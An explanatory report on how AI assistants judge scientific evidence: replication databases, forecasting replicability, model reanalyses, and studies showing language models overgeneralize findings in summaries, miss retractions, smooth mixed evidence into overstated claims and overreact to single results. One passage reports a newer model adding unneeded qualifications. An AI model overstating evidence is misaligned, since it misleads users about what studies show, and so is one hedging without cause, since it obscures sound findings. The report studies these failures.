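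In *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database*, Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) estimate that the replicability of over 95% of psychological research is unknown. Weinerova and colleagues call FLoRA "neither comprehensive nor representative". It mostly includes studies that their authors label as replications, and Holzmeister and colleagues suspect that many authors avoid the label because it makes a paper harder to publish. Other replications are in the supplementary files of large projects or are never published in a journal.

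The labels in the FLoRA database, such as "successful", "failed" and "mixed", follow the replication authors' own description of their result, so two teams with the app result above could get different labels. FORRT tells users to treat the labels as a starting point and read the reports. The database does not contain statistical data, so an assistant has to open the replication to find the new effect size and sample. It also has to check that the replication tested the claim the user is asking about, because one paper may make several.

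An assistant should give extra weight to replications that are registered reports. Before the researchers collect data, a journal reviews their plan and commits to publishing the result whatever it is. This removes most of the pressure to find something significant.

A meta-analysis can be more informative than any single replication, but only if it includes the studies that found no effect. Pooling only the 158 significant app studies from the previous section's example would give a very precise but badly inflated estimate. An assistant that finds a meta-analysis should check whether it included a search for unpublished studies and a test for publication bias.

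Retraction records don't show whether a finding replicates. Journals usually retract papers because of serious error or misconduct. A failed replication is not in itself a reason to retract, so most findings that fail to replicate remain in the literature without a warning. Retractions are easier to look up than replications. The reference manager Zotero flags retracted papers using data from Retraction Watch, and a newer add-on flags replications using FLoRA.

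Language models have done badly at noticing retractions without a lookup of this kind. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025), GPT-4o mini assessed 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested free tools including ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and the medical assistant OpenEvidence, and concluded that none could reliably detect or exclude retracted studies. These results cover older models and free products, so they don't show how well a current model does with a retraction database to search. A better model would still need the lookup, because a journal can retract a paper after the model's training ends.

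Searching may also be harder for models than interpreting what they find. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on the steps of a replication, from finding suitable data to judging the outcome. GPT-5 and o3 scored above 90 out of 100 at interpreting results, but the models were noticeably worse at finding data on the web.

### When a search finds nothing

If an assistant searches a database that contains half of all existing replications and finds no match, the chance that a replication exists falls from 5% to about 3% for an obscure finding, and from 80% to 67% for a famous one. Probably nobody has tried to replicate the obscure finding, whereas the search probably missed a replication of the famous one.

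These percentages are invented, but they show why "no replication found" is a statement about the search. To judge how much weight to give it, a reader needs to know where and when the assistant searched, or that it relied only on memory and didn't search.

A search that finds no replications is also no evidence that the finding is true or false. A finding that nobody has tested is as credible as its design, sample and p-value make it. For a famous finding, a lack of published replications may even be a slightly bad sign. Weinerova and colleagues say that PhD students often try to repeat earlier results, fail, and regard the outcome as unpublishable. If failures are less likely to be published, they will be overrepresented among the replications that a search misses.

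Reading the later papers that cite a study is a poor substitute for searching for its replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 articles from 2008 that the 2015 psychology project tried to replicate. Less than 3% of the articles that later cited the originals also cited the replication. A failed replication reduced citations of the original by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

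*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) found a clearer effect in a larger sample. Citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate fell by an average of 14%, and the decline grew over time. The two results are compatible, since a study of 98 articles could easily miss an effect of this size. Most citations continue even after a 14% decline, so a model that learns about a finding from the papers that cite it will mostly be exposed to the original claim and seldom to the failed replication.

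### Can people or machines predict replication?

When no one has tried to replicate a finding, a forecast may be better than assuming even odds. SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on replication outcomes. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each paper and then gave probabilities, which the researchers combined.

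*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts from prediction markets and discussion groups against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Both methods had an AUC of 0.76, which means a finding that replicated had a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that didn't. With only 37 outcomes, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points. The Center for Open Science gives higher accuracy figures, 76% and 78%, but these use whichever metric made each method look best. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time over 132 replications, which is more reassuring.

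The three AI systems described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) did worse. They were built for SCORE, and none could tell replicable claims from the rest. This may be because the developers had few replication outcomes to work with and designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements instead.

The Center for Open Science then ran a three-round public competition for automated forecasts, starting in 2025. The organisers scored each entry by its average squared error, or Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% again scores 0.25.

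| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

After the first round, teams could train on its outcomes, and their forecasts improved a great deal. The third round used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. The forecasts still separated stronger claims from weaker ones but were too confident. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have become used to the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, whereas only 46% of the new claims replicated.

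The competition results probably make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because the organisers represented each team by its best-scoring model, which is another case of the winner's curse. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before considering automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research.

Markets that combine people and software may help estimate whether a finding will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside simple software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets generally matched or beat agent-only markets, except in marketing and education. But the test covered only 30 findings, five in each field, so the differences between fields mean little.

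Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had GPT-4o and three small open models play the participants in 14 studies, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if a successful replication counts as the positive answer, predicting replication every time would score 78%.

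Newer models might do better, but testing them is becoming harder because the SCORE outcomes are now public, and a model trained on them could recall an answer instead of forecasting it. Even a good forecast would only adjust the odds for an untested finding, whose replication status would still be "none found".

### Why rerunning the original analysis is not a replication

Current models can already check a finding by reanalysing the study's data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a central claim and a data set for each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own code without seeing the original, and was told not to copy any statistic from the paper. It analysed each study five times, and the researchers averaged the effect sizes.

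For 11 studies, no run gave a usable effect size. In the other 169, the model reached the same conclusion as the original paper 80% of the time. Its estimate was within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in half. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 gave similar results, with 34% and 31% of estimates within 0.05.

For 82 of the studies, the researchers could compare Claude with human analysts who had worked from the same papers. Claude reached the original conclusion in 95% of these studies and the humans in 83%. This doesn't make Claude the better analyst, because the humans were free to choose any defensible analysis, while Claude's instructions may have kept it closer to the published one. Claude's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original effect sizes but only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates.

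A reanalysis can reveal a coding mistake or a result that depends on one debatable choice, but it can't show that the sample was unusually favourable. If Claude reanalysed the scores of the 40 students in the app study, it should get d = 0.70 again, whatever the true effect is. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not test whether a finding holds in new data.

Where the original data were unavailable, they gave the model data from a replication, and in those cases its estimates matched the published effects less often. Other researchers had collected those data, so the model analysed an existing replication rather than carrying out a new one.

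Reproducing a result from the original data is also not a good guide to whether it will replicate. Across SCORE, different measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. Economics had one of the best reproduction records but the lowest replication rate of the six fields, although the small number of papers makes that ranking uncertain. For many papers, a reproduction can't even be attempted, because the SCORE researchers found data available for only 24% of the 600 papers they checked.

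## Do language models overstate single studies when they summarize them?

An assistant could summarize the paper on the 40 students as "memory-training apps improve memory". That sentence covers every such app and everyone who might use one, and it omits that the evidence is one small study. It is an overgeneralization, a conclusion broader than the one in the original text.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models overstate studies when summarizing them. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two behavioural science journals. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles. Four of the models (GPT-3.5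 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2) were in wide use when the study began in January 2024. The researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Three ways to broaden a conclusion

Two coders searched the claims about results in every text for generic statements, present-tense claims and recommendations. A text with any of these counted as "generalized". A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

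Generic statements describe a whole category without specifying how many of its members the result applies to. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

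Changing the past tense to the present makes one study's result sound like a general fact. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

A summary that makes a recommendation goes beyond the original if the original only described a result. According to one abstract, the findings supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention", meaning for people who already have heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients. The change is small because the abstract already came close to giving advice.

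### Results for the ten models

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The models differed a great deal, and the 100 medical abstracts that all ten summarized allow the clearest comparison. Only 20 of those abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries contained one under three prompts, with a dash for combinations the researchers did not test.

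| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

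The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. That range covers all three prompts and comes from subtracting the 20 originals that were already broad from the numbers in the table.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that six models broadened conclusions significantly: GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and both LLaMA models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, and the researchers suggest using Claude for science summaries.

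That advice treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. The model doubled the number of generalized texts from 20 to 40, one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. The p-values were on either side of 0.05, at 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Claude's odds ratio was 2.3 (95% confidence interval about 0.95 to 5.5), so the data are compatible with both no change and a fivefold increase in the odds. ChatGPT-4.5 also misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis, so "five of ten models" would be a fair count too. Claude 2 did stay close to the originals, but the number of generalized texts rose with each newer Claude model.

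The LLaMA models also got worse, as did the GPT models except ChatGPT-4.5, which was then a research preview. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is responsible. People who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so the model learns to produce them. Their study doesn't test this explanation. *Generics in science communication* suggests another explanation, because the models in that study rated generic scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did.

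The paper describes LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries as 39 times more likely to contain a generalized conclusion, but that number is an odds ratio. In the table, the share of generalized texts rose from 20% to 89%, a factor of about four and a half. Odds ratios are much larger than ratios of shares when an outcome is common, so an assistant that repeated "39 times more likely" would be exaggerating the result.

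### Asking for accuracy made most models worse

The "step by step" prompt, which also included an instruction to take a deep breath, made no significant difference overall. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). With DeepSeek, the number of generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Of the models tested with this prompt, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

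Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this is like people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. The length of the summaries, which the analysis did not adjust for, may also have played a part. One broad claim is enough for a summary to count as generalized, so a prompt that draws out a longer summary gives the model more chances to make one. The researchers also tried only one wording of each prompt, and an expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought that more work on prompts might have clarified the results.

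Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Developers can change this setting, but many chat applications do not let users do so.

### How the models compared with expert writers

For the 100 clinical articles, the researchers compared the model summaries with short summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

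This figure is also an odds ratio. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, about 55% of the model summaries would have. It also averages very different results, from an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The researchers did not include any Claude model in this comparison.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, acknowledge that people who read a model's summary would often have read no summary otherwise, and that even an exaggerated one may then be better than none. They also cite a study in which ten physicians rated the best models' summaries of clinical texts as good as medical experts' summaries in 45% of cases and better in 36%. But they argue that readers of those texts had the background to fill in what was missing. The conditions under which a research result holds are part of the result, and even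 an informed reader can't guess them if the summary omits them.

### The score mostly measures tense

Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence justified the claim, so a broader conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch questions using the abstract as the standard of comparison.

A more specific weakness of the coding is that tense seems to decide nearly every case. In the paper's counts for the four older models, the number of summaries coded as overgeneralized equals the number that moved from past to present tense under every prompt. With the plain request, for example, both numbers were 41 of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo, 43 for LLaMA 2 70B and 10 for Claude 2. Changes to generic wording were more frequent (51 for GPT-4 Turbo), but at least ten of those must have been in summaries of texts that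 were already broad, so they did not affect the count.

A change of tense can matter, but sometimes it is trivial. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated with" fewer such cancers in the same group. The paper lists this as an example of overgeneralization.

The coding also ignores most of what a reader needs in order to judge a small study. Consider two summaries of the app study:

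- "Students who used the app scored significantly higher than those who did not."
- "In this study of 40 students, the app improves scores by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 point to 13."

The first would count as a restricted conclusion, although it omits the sample size, the effect size and the uncertainty. The second includes all three but would count as generalized because it uses "improves". Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make their models summarize results in the past tense, which would lower the overgeneralization score but would not add any of the missing figures.

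The coding doesn't capture whether a summary leaves out the size of an effect, as one of the paper's own examples shows. An abstract on climate disinformation gave four effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.33 for the harm the disinformation did. The coders flagged a sentence from ChatGPT-4 for its generic wording. It states that disinformation "significantly undermines" people's beliefs and gives none of the effect sizes. Putting the sentence in the past tense would still have left out how large the effect was.

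The texts also came from some of the world's most selective journals, and the researchers did not separate small studies from large ones. Their results show that many models from 2023 to early 2025 made conclusions sound more general and permanent, but not whether models treat a trial with 40 participants differently from one with 4,000.

### What tests of newer models show

No one appears to have published a rerun of this test on models from 2026. Spitale and Germani still relied on the 2025 figures in October 2026. But several newer studies examine related tasks.

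Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 completed clinical trials from ClinicalTrials.gov for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record. One person then rated 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six scales from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for conveying statistics correctly but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, which means that between 45% and 73% of the rated summaries got the lowest score on that scale. The three models had broadly similar results. With one rater and 51 summaries, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a model can copy the statistics correctly and still draw conclusions that the trial doesn't support.

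Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Human raters, who did not know which was which, ranked the human summaries higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons and found them more faithful on average. Only some of the material was science, and the raters did not look specifically for overgeneralization. For science news, the human summaries did worse than the average model when automated checks compared each summary only with the source paper, apparently because their writers had added background. They did better once the checks allowed outside knowledge.

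The best choice of model may also have changed since 2025. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how much models alter the certainty of a statement when they rewrite it, for example as news. It used one of the Claude 4.5 models as its example of high distortion in rewriting scientific findings and GPT-5.4 nano as its example of low distortion. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied long reports that combine many sources in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They found that two GPT-5.6 models materially overstated roughly a quarter of their main claims, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Neither task is the same as summarizing one paper, but the results give little support to the advice to choose Claude.

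Some newer models make the opposite mistake. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra toned down 38% of the claims in them and retracted another 8%. GPT-4o toned down 15% and retracted 0.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 toned down 12% and retracted 0.4%. Two PhD students checked a selection of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatement, but that most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader.

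When the models only had to polish a paragraph, they added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had, but GPT-5.5, GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all added more when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph. The accuracy prompt had the opposite effect in 2025, although revising a paragraph is a different task from summarizing a paper. The warning against asking for accuracy may therefore no longer apply, but only a new test on summaries could settle that.

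### The abstract may already be too confident

A summary that matches an abstract perfectly can still overstate the study. Models often have only the abstract to work from because the full paper is behind a paywall. To test whether this matters, Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave about 14,000 full papers from eight journals to the open model GPT-OSS 120B. For each paper, the model identified the main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion.

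In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually address limitations and other explanations. It was strongest in the abstract in some journals, including one on healthcare, and in the conclusion in others. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections. A model that reads only abstracts would therefore tend to overstate certainty in most of these fields, even if it summarized the abstracts accurately.

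All the journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and all the ratings come from one model. Thelwall chose not to compare the ratings with human ones because he wanted to know how a model would read the text. He also measured only the strength of the wording, so the ratings don't show whether a strong claim in an abstract was justified or whether a cautious discussion mentioned, for example, that the study had 40 participants.

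Abstracts may also be getting more confident. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common, while "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed about as frequent. This is consistent with models removing caution when authors use them for editing, but doesn't prove that they do. Thelwall cites an analysis of 2,652 articles in *Science* that found that cautious wording declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

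### People exaggerate too

Models learn from human writing, and scientists often state their conclusions broadly. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and the behavioural science journals already contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. These figures come from the same coding, so they too may largely reflect a habit of writing in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier studies, including research on press releases and health news, which found that scientists and science reporters often exaggerate.

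Exaggeration can build up as researchers cite one another. Spitale and Germani describe a study that traced the whole citation network around a single claim. Authors had restated findings without their conditions and turned hypotheses into facts merely by citing them. These distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

The comparison with NEJM Journal Watch sets a high standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to hype a result than doctors writing for other doctors, because attention can bring funding and prestige. They did not compare the models with press releases or newspaper articles, so a model that exaggerates more than a medical expert could still exaggerate less than the news story its user would otherwise have read.

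### How often summaries leave out the sample size

Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, counted missing details in summaries from their newsletter, which uses OpenAI models (mainly gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in the period they studied) to summarize clinical trials for doctors. The newsletter gives the models only the abstracts, because most of the full papers are behind paywalls. A reviewer checked summaries of 96 trials, counting a detail as correct only if the summary included it and got it right.

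| Detail | Correct with "Summarize this abstract" | Correct with a detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |

With the plain request, more than half of the summaries omitted the sample size or got it wrong, the worst result for any detail checked. The summaries usually named the patients and the outcome, so they would have seemed complete. Most of the missing information appeared when the detailed prompt listed the elements to include. This suggests that the model could find the sample size but did not treat it as essential.

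These results are for an old model and don't show how current ones perform. Zorcic and colleagues later checked 30 newsletter summaries from September and October 2025 and found only one with a wrong sample size. But they counted only false statements, not omissions, so the check doesn't show how often the summaries left out the sample size.

Giving a model the whole paper doesn't guarantee a better summary. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites a study in which GPT wrote new abstracts from full trial reports. The new abstracts were easier to read than the originals but covered substantially fewer items from CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, which includes the number of people analysed and any harms.

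Human authors also leave out many of these items. Among 356 abstracts of surgical trials, fewer than half gave the number of people analysed, even after the checklist came out. An assistant that sees only such an abstract can't report the number, but it can tell the user that it is missing.

Zorcic and colleagues did not check effect sizes, confidence intervals or limitations, and there appear to be no published counts of how often current models leave these out when they summarize a single study. Nobody yet knows how often an assistant summarizing the app study would mention that the study had only 40 students, or that the benefit could be anywhere from less than one point to 13.

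## Do models give weak studies less weight when they combine several?

Suppose an assistant finds two studies of the memory app, the original with 40 students in total (d = 0.70) and the replication with 200 students per group (d = 0.25). A simple average of the two effects is 0.48. A systematic reviewer, who gathers and combines all the studies on a question, would usually weight each study by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. The standard errors are 0.316 and 0.10, so the weights are 10 and 100, and the small study gets 9% of the total weight. The combined estimate is (10 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.25) / 110 = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.48.

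This calculation assumes that both studies measured the same true effect. When results differ by more than chance would explain, reviewers often use a random-effects meta-analysis, which increases every study's variance by an estimate of how much the true effects vary. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example with two large trials of a cholera vaccine. One trial found 76% fewer cases with the vaccine and the other 45% fewer. Precision alone would have given the first trial 65% of the weight, but the random-effects model gave each about half. The combined estimate was 64% fewer cases, with an interval from 19% to 84%. Ignoring the disagreement would have given a misleadingly narrow interval, from 62% to 73%. A drawback of evening out the weights is that small studies count for more, including any with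 inflated estimates.

Neither method corrects for bias. The biased study imagined earlier, with 2,000 students per group, would get 99% of the weight when combined with the 40-student study. Reviewers therefore judge each study's risk of bias separately. They then rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, usually with a system called GRADE. They lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or conflicting results.

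### Same studies, different conclusions

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviewers from the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments. The model receives the studies behind the review's conclusion, but not the review itself, and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers had data but could not draw a conclusion from them, and "insufficient data" means there was too little to analyse.

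The researchers tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Models designed to reason at length did not consistently beat the others, and extra training on medical text mostly made models worse.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose. They often answered "no difference" instead. They also matched the reviewers less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did.

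A second prompt told the models to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence using a table of levels. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. With this prompt, the models also summarized each study first and answered from the summaries alone, so some of DeepSeek V3's loss may come from details the summaries left out.

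### Missing scepticism or harder questions?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism toward weak findings. Some of their evidence supports this, but the fall in DeepSeek V3's accuracy, from 92% when every study agreed with the review to 41% when none did, is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. Nobody checked the agreement by hand. The 92% is unsurprising, because the model had already answered those questions correctly from each study alone. The 41% is more interesting, because it suggests that the model sometimes got the right answer from a set of studies after failing with every one of them alone.

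Questions where no study agrees with the review can also be hard for reasons unrelated to scepticism. Suppose five studies of 40 students each find d = 0.3. None is significant alone (p = 0.34), but together they give p = 0.03. A reviewer would conclude that the app helps, while a model that counted verdicts would answer "no difference". The model's mistake would be failing to pool the data, which more scepticism would not fix.

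Some of the models' confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" also reflects how different reviewers write. Annotators used "no difference" when the reviewers reported no significant difference and "uncertain effect" when the reviewers wrote that they were too unsure to judge, but both labels can fit the same wide interval around zero. On a question about whether surgical drainage prevents a build-up of fluid, DeepSeek V3 pointed out that the two trials conflicted and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference, so the answer was marked wrong, though not because the model was too incautious. None of the 24 models got this question right.

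Other failures do look like a lack of scepticism. One question was whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 noted that fatigue fell significantly with the drug but not with the placebo, and concluded that the drug works. That comparison doesn't show a difference between the groups, because a significant change and a nonsignificant one can be almost the same size. The reviewers' answer was "no difference", and again every model was wrong. On another question, about daily COVID-19 testing in schools, the reviewers called the effect uncertain because of missing test data and a wide confidence interval. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem, and answered "no difference".

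Both of these questions rest on a single study, and no model reached 60% accuracy on the single-study questions. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in reading one study critically, before weighing it against others. The reviewers also had an advantage, because the models got only the abstract for about two-thirds of the studies. The researchers did not test how well people would do with the same material.

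The best evidence that models lack scepticism is the direction of their errors. They consistently avoided "uncertain effect", whereas if the questions were merely ambiguous, we would expect them to overuse that answer about as often as they underused it. But MedEvidence can't show how models treat a weak positive finding. It counts a conclusion that a treatment "may" reduce an outcome simply as "lower", so a model gets full marks without expressing any caution. The researchers also discarded conclusions where reviewers found a difference but were very uncertain about it, which would often include conclusions based on a small study with an impressive result.

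A cleaner test would keep the findings fixed and change only the sample sizes or the quality of the methods. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) changed the findings instead in *MedMeta*. They gave models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, the abstracts behind 81 meta-analyses and asked for a conclusion. The best average score was 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract, scores fell to about 1, because the models based their conclusions on the false evidence. Ha and colleagues regard this as a serious vulnerability, but a model asked to combine a dozen abstracts that all report that a drug fails has little reason to conclude that it works. The experiment shows that models rely on the documents they are given, but it doesn't test whether they rely on weak documents as much as strong ones.

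### Overreacting to single results

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured more directly, and with newer models, how much one result changes the probability a model gives a hypothesis. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. They then showed the models up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each result asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment that the models did not see.

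The researchers converted each probability p that a model stated into log-odds, ln(p / (1 – p)). The weight a model gives a result is its log-odds after the result minus its log-odds before. The researchers then estimated a slope, β, which compares these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A β of 1 means that the changes are the right size on average, and a β below 1 means that they are too large.

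Every model overreacted to the results, with a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the small open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. If a model with that β went from 50% to 80% after one result, the evidence would on average have justified a move to only about 54%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. The models' stated probabilities also depended on the order of the results, which should not matter when the evidence is the same.

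Both frontier models usually gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one, Claude Opus 5 about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that neither model had a significantly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%.

We would expect a reader who takes a single small study too seriously to overreact to one result, but Igoe and colleagues did not vary sample size. They gave the models short standardized entries from laboratory and genetic data sets, and even a precise result could deserve little weight because it came from a different drug or cell type.

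### How research agents smooth over mixed evidence

People who want several studies combined increasingly use research agents, which search the web and write a long report with citations. Singha Roy and colleagues, whose results for GPT and Claude models came up in the previous section, call the typical failure of these reports "smoothing". A smoothed claim has some support in the sources, but it is stronger or broader than the sources as a whole justify. Their method for detecting it, SmoothScore, has five steps:

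1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping their qualifications.
2. For each conclusion, it searches every cited document twice, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that contradicts or limits the claim.
3. It lists the aspects of the claim that the documents address, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
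5. A second model, GPT-5, scores the claim from 1 to 5 by how much it would have to change to fit the evidence.

A score of 1 means the claim can stand as written, and a 2 means it needs only a caveat. A 3 means the claim needs a material change, for example to its scope or confidence. A 4 means the conclusion must become much narrower or openly mixed, and a 5 means it needs to be replaced.

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The table shows each system's lowest and highest results across the datasets.

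| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
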